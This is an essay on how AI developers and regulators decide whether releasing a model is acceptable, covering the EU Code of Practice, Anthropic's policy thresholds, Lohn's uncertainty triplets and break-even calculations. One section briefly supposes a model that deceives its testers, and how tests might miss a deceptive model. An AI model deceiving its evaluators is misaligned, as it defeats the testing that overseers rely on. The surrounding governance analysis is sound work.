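Signatories of the code have to leave a safety margin when they apply their tiers. The margin should allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understate its abilities, and safeguards that fail. Signatories should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been.

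Suppose a company's dangerous tier begins at a score of 70% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Its earlier models gained up to 12 points when outsiders found better prompts, and up to 8 more when the company gave them new tools. The company could subtract both and treat any model that scores above 50% as having reached the tier. This margin accounts for some of the uncertainty without a probability, and the company can check it later by counting how many models gained more than 20 points. However, if a model that scores 40% can already help someone build a weapon, the tier begins at too high a score and the margin is too small to correct for it.

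The code calls for an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify how large it should be. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold buffer between its current models and a dangerous capability. In October 2024 the company replaced this with more general requirements because it thought the science of testing was too immature to support a precise figure. That is a fair reason to distrust the sixfold figure, but a developer that can't estimate how large a margin it needs will also struggle to show that its margin is appropriate.

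### Who checks the argument

Under the code, developers send a "Model Report" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable, the test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer also has to list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, which makes Toulmin's rebuttal compulsory. If one of those conditions occurs, the developer has to update the report. Developers generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months even if none of them occurs.

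The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before release. A developer can submit it on the day the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the office has received an interim version and believes the developer is acting in good faith. The developer therefore decides whether to release the model, and the office may not see the full argument until afterwards.

Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model the developer already considers safe. To qualify, it must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and raise no materially different danger. A cheaper version of an existing model might qualify, but a new, more capable one usually would not. The second exception is for a developer that searched early and found no qualified evaluator.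 It must then treat the missing evaluation as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

These outsiders test the model, but they don't have to review the reasoning that leads from the test results to a judgment of "acceptable". Anthropic's external reviewers assess the risk report rather than test the model. They judge whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether Anthropic was right to remove material from the public version. Their review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times and must approve the choice of reviewers.

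At Anthropic, the chief executive and the "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Trust learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the claim that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other developers would create anyway. External reviewers get 30 days to comment, and the reports come out every three to six months instead of with each release, so a review can arrive after the model is in use.

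An announcement in November 2026 exposed an ambiguity in these rules. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met its automated-research threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true. But mandatory external review depends on whether a *model* has met the threshold, so Anthropic could argue that it has met the threshold as a company but has no model that requires a review.

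### The code's legal force

The code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that have not signed have to show compliance another way. Following the code does not conclusively prove compliance, so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

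On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine a developer up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Just before then, its evaluation unit had only 36 staff (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

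### Refusing a release without a probability

A developer can also refuse to release a model because it falls short of a fixed standard, for example if it deceives its testers more often than the company allows.

A developer can withhold a model without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. A failed test supports withholding the model more directly than a passed test supports releasing it. If a model deceives its testers, the developer knows that it can deceive people, but if it doesn't, justifying a release requires arguing that the tests would have revealed a deceptive model. Someone still has to decide how much deception is too much, but that is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

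Repeated attempts can weaken a standard of this kind. If a flawed model has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests, and a developer tries five equally flawed versions, the chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%,

assuming that the results are independent. A developer can reduce this problem by keeping some tests in reserve for the version it intends to release.

Anthropic announced a broader refusal on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's policy requires a delay only under the two conditions described earlier, but the company also promises to "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It has a lot of discretion over when such a pause ends.

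### Asking for the evidence on each side

A company facing a decision about a possible catastrophe will usually ask experts how likely it is. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), thinks this question hides how much the experts don't know. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

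Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Here is what each question gives for the chance of rolling a star:

| Measure | Question for the expert | Answer for the die |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is it? | 1/3, the share of stars among the sides seen |
| Belief | How strong is the evidence that it will happen? | 1/6, since one side certainly has a star |
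| Plausibility | How strong is the evidence that it will not happen? Subtract the answer from 1. | 4/6, since only two sides are certainly blank |
| Ignorance | How much of the necessary information is missing? | 3/6, the unseen sides |

Lohn writes the answers as a triplet of certainty that the harm will occur (C), certainty that it will not (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to 1. The triplet for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. In Dempster–Shafer theory, belief is C and plausibility is C + I. An analyst who doubts an expert can move part of the expert's certainty into ignorance. If the analyst considers the expert 30% reliable, [0.2, 0.8, 0] becomes [0.06, 0.24, 0.7].

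The triplet distinguishes opinions that would look the same as a single probability. An expert who has weighed all the evidence and found three-quarters of it reassuring could give a 25% chance of extinction and mean [0.25, 0.75, 0]. An expert who has hardly any evidence either way could also say 25% but mean [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Plausibility is 0.25 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

Lohn calculates the probability as C/(C + N), which leaves ignorance out. In the second case, C and N make up only 0.4% of the triplet, and the 25% is based on them alone. Subjective logic instead adds a share of the ignorance to C, set by a base rate. It would give 50% with a base rate of 0.5 and about 1% with a base rate of 0.01. When ignorance is this high, the triplet is more informative than any single probability calculated from it.

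### The break-even probability

Suppose that releasing a model is worth B, that a certain harm would cost H, and that the release would cause the harm with probability p. If not releasing it is worth nothing, the expected gain from release is

B − pH,

which is positive only if p is below B/H. If B is $2 billion and H is $1 trillion, the break-even probability is 0.2%. An expert who can't give an exact probability may still be able to give a range:

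| Expert's range for p | Expected gain at the low end | Expected gain at the high end | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.1% | $1.9 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% to 5% | −$3 billion | −$48 billion | No |
| 0.05% to 1% | $1.5 billion | −$8 billion | Depends on p |

In the first two rows, the company doesn't need a better estimate, even though each range covers a factor of ten. The expert only has to be right about whether the probability is above or below 0.2%.

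In the third row, the company needs a further rule. A worst-case rule uses the high end of the range and forbids the release. The company could instead minimize its largest possible regret. Releasing the model could turn out $8 billion worse than withholding it, while withholding it could forgo $1.5 billion, so the company should still withhold it. In general, the regret rule allows a release if the midpoint of the range is below B/H. The midpoint here is 0.525%, well above 0.2%. For a range this wide, the midpoint is only a little more than half the high end, so the regret rule is at most about twice as lenient as the worst-case rule.

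The company could also change what it releases. Suppose that limiting the model to vetted customers would keep 60% of the benefit and make the harm ten times less likely. The break-even probability would fall to 0.12%, but the expert's range would fall to between 0.005% and 0.1%, entirely below it. The company could then release the restricted version without settling the original question, though it would need evidence for the tenfold reduction. More testing is another option, but it is worth the delay only if the results could move the whole range above or below the break-even probability.

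### How combining experts can change the decision

When there are several experts, the decision can depend on how an analyst combines their answers. Lohn gives an example of two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. The table compares the results with a break-even probability of 10%, treating belief and plausibility as the ends of a range. This is a simplification, as Lohn warns that belief and plausibility are not always limits on a probability.

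| Treatment of the experts' remaining 85% and 80% | Rule for combining them | Belief | Plausibility | Does release pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 | No |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 | Yes |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 | Depends |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Logarithmic pooling | 0.17 | 0.17 | No |

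Both experts gave figures above 10%, yet Dempster's rule produces 4.2%. The rule treats the experts as independent sources, and since each thinks a catastrophe is less likely than not, combining their figures makes it seem even less likely. Yager's rule treats the conflict between the experts as ignorance instead of discarding it. Logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging, is for experts who have judged the same evidence. Lohn doesn't apply it to these triplets, but doing so gives 17%.

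The right rule for combining the experts' answers depends mainly on whether the experts had separate evidence, and two people who have read the same papers on AI risk don't. But an analyst who wanted to release the model could still pick Dempster's rule after seeing the answers. A company should therefore choose the rule before it asks the experts, just as developers are supposed to define their tiers before they test a model.

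Lohn calls the variety of results "an important shortcoming" and accepts that experts may find belief and plausibility as hard to estimate as probability. Experts have also had less practice estimating them. Lohn's main aim is to communicate uncertainty better, and the triplets do that well, but they don't give a decision-maker a limit on how much plausibility is acceptable.

### Objections to worst-case rules

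Signatories of the EU code recognise the importance of the precautionary principle when the available data aren't enough to fully assess a risk. A worst-case rule is one simple way to apply the principle, but it treats ignorance as danger. An expert who knows nothing about a model has the triplet [0, 0, 1], so the plausibility of a catastrophe is 1 and the rule forbids the release. This gives a company a reason to choose experts who offer narrow ranges, even if those experts don't know enough to justify them.

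The rule also depends only on the high end of the range. With a break-even probability of 0.2%, it blocks release whether the high end is 0.3% or 30%, so one pessimist on a panel of a hundred could block every release.

Another objection is that withholding a model also has a worst case. If a less careful competitor takes the market, withholding the model could increase the total danger, which is Anthropic's reason for not promising to pause alone. The decision-maker then has to compare two worst cases, which requires knowing how likely each one is.

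The marginal risk argument is easy to abuse. Suppose that ten companies each have a model that could enable the same attack by itself. Withdrawing one model wouldn't reduce the danger, so each company could truthfully say that its marginal risk was zero, even though the ten models together create all of the danger. Anthropic is right to require approval from its board and the Trust for decisions that rely heavily on this reasoning.

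Despite these problems, a worst-case rule is a reasonable default when a delay would do little harm and a failure would do permanent harm. A company that mistakenly refuses to release a model can reverse that decision a few months later. The rule is harder to defend when people would die because of the delay, for example if it held back a useful medical model.

### Who should set the acceptable risk

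The developer's values for B and H may differ greatly from the public's. In the $1 trillion example, suppose that the company is worth $50 billion and can't lose more than that. Its own break-even probability is then

$2 billion / $50 billion = 4%,

which is 20 times the 0.2% for society as a whole. If the expert's range is 0.05% to 1%, release clearly pays for the company but not necessarily for everyone else. Counting the benefits to users narrows the gap. If they gained another $18 billion that the company couldn't collect, society's break-even probability would be 2%, and release would pay across the whole range.

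The EU code leaves this choice to developers. CSET argues in its analysis of the code that developers must at least fix their criteria in advance, so they can't adjust them to suit a particular release. This safeguard is only partial, because developers can update their criteria if they explain the change and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. The code doesn't set a waiting period between such an update and a release that relies on it.

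A developer may want to change its policy often. Anthropic revised its policy four times between April and July 2026, changing its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once. Under the July version, a model would not cross the automated-research threshold if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic published its reasons for the changes, but outsiders could not block them. In November the company determined that it had met the revised threshold anyway, which counts against the suspicion that it had changed the threshold to avoid crossing it.

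Giving developers a large role makes sense because they know their models best, and a unit of 36 people would struggle to write detailed tests for every new model. But a regulator can decide how much risk is acceptable without designing the tests, as the British regulators did at Sizewell.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for laws requiring risk assessments, audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like that of employees. These evaluators could check whether a developer's argument is sound and whether the developer has met its own criteria, but not settle how much danger the public should accept in return for a model's benefits, because that depends on whose gains and losses count.
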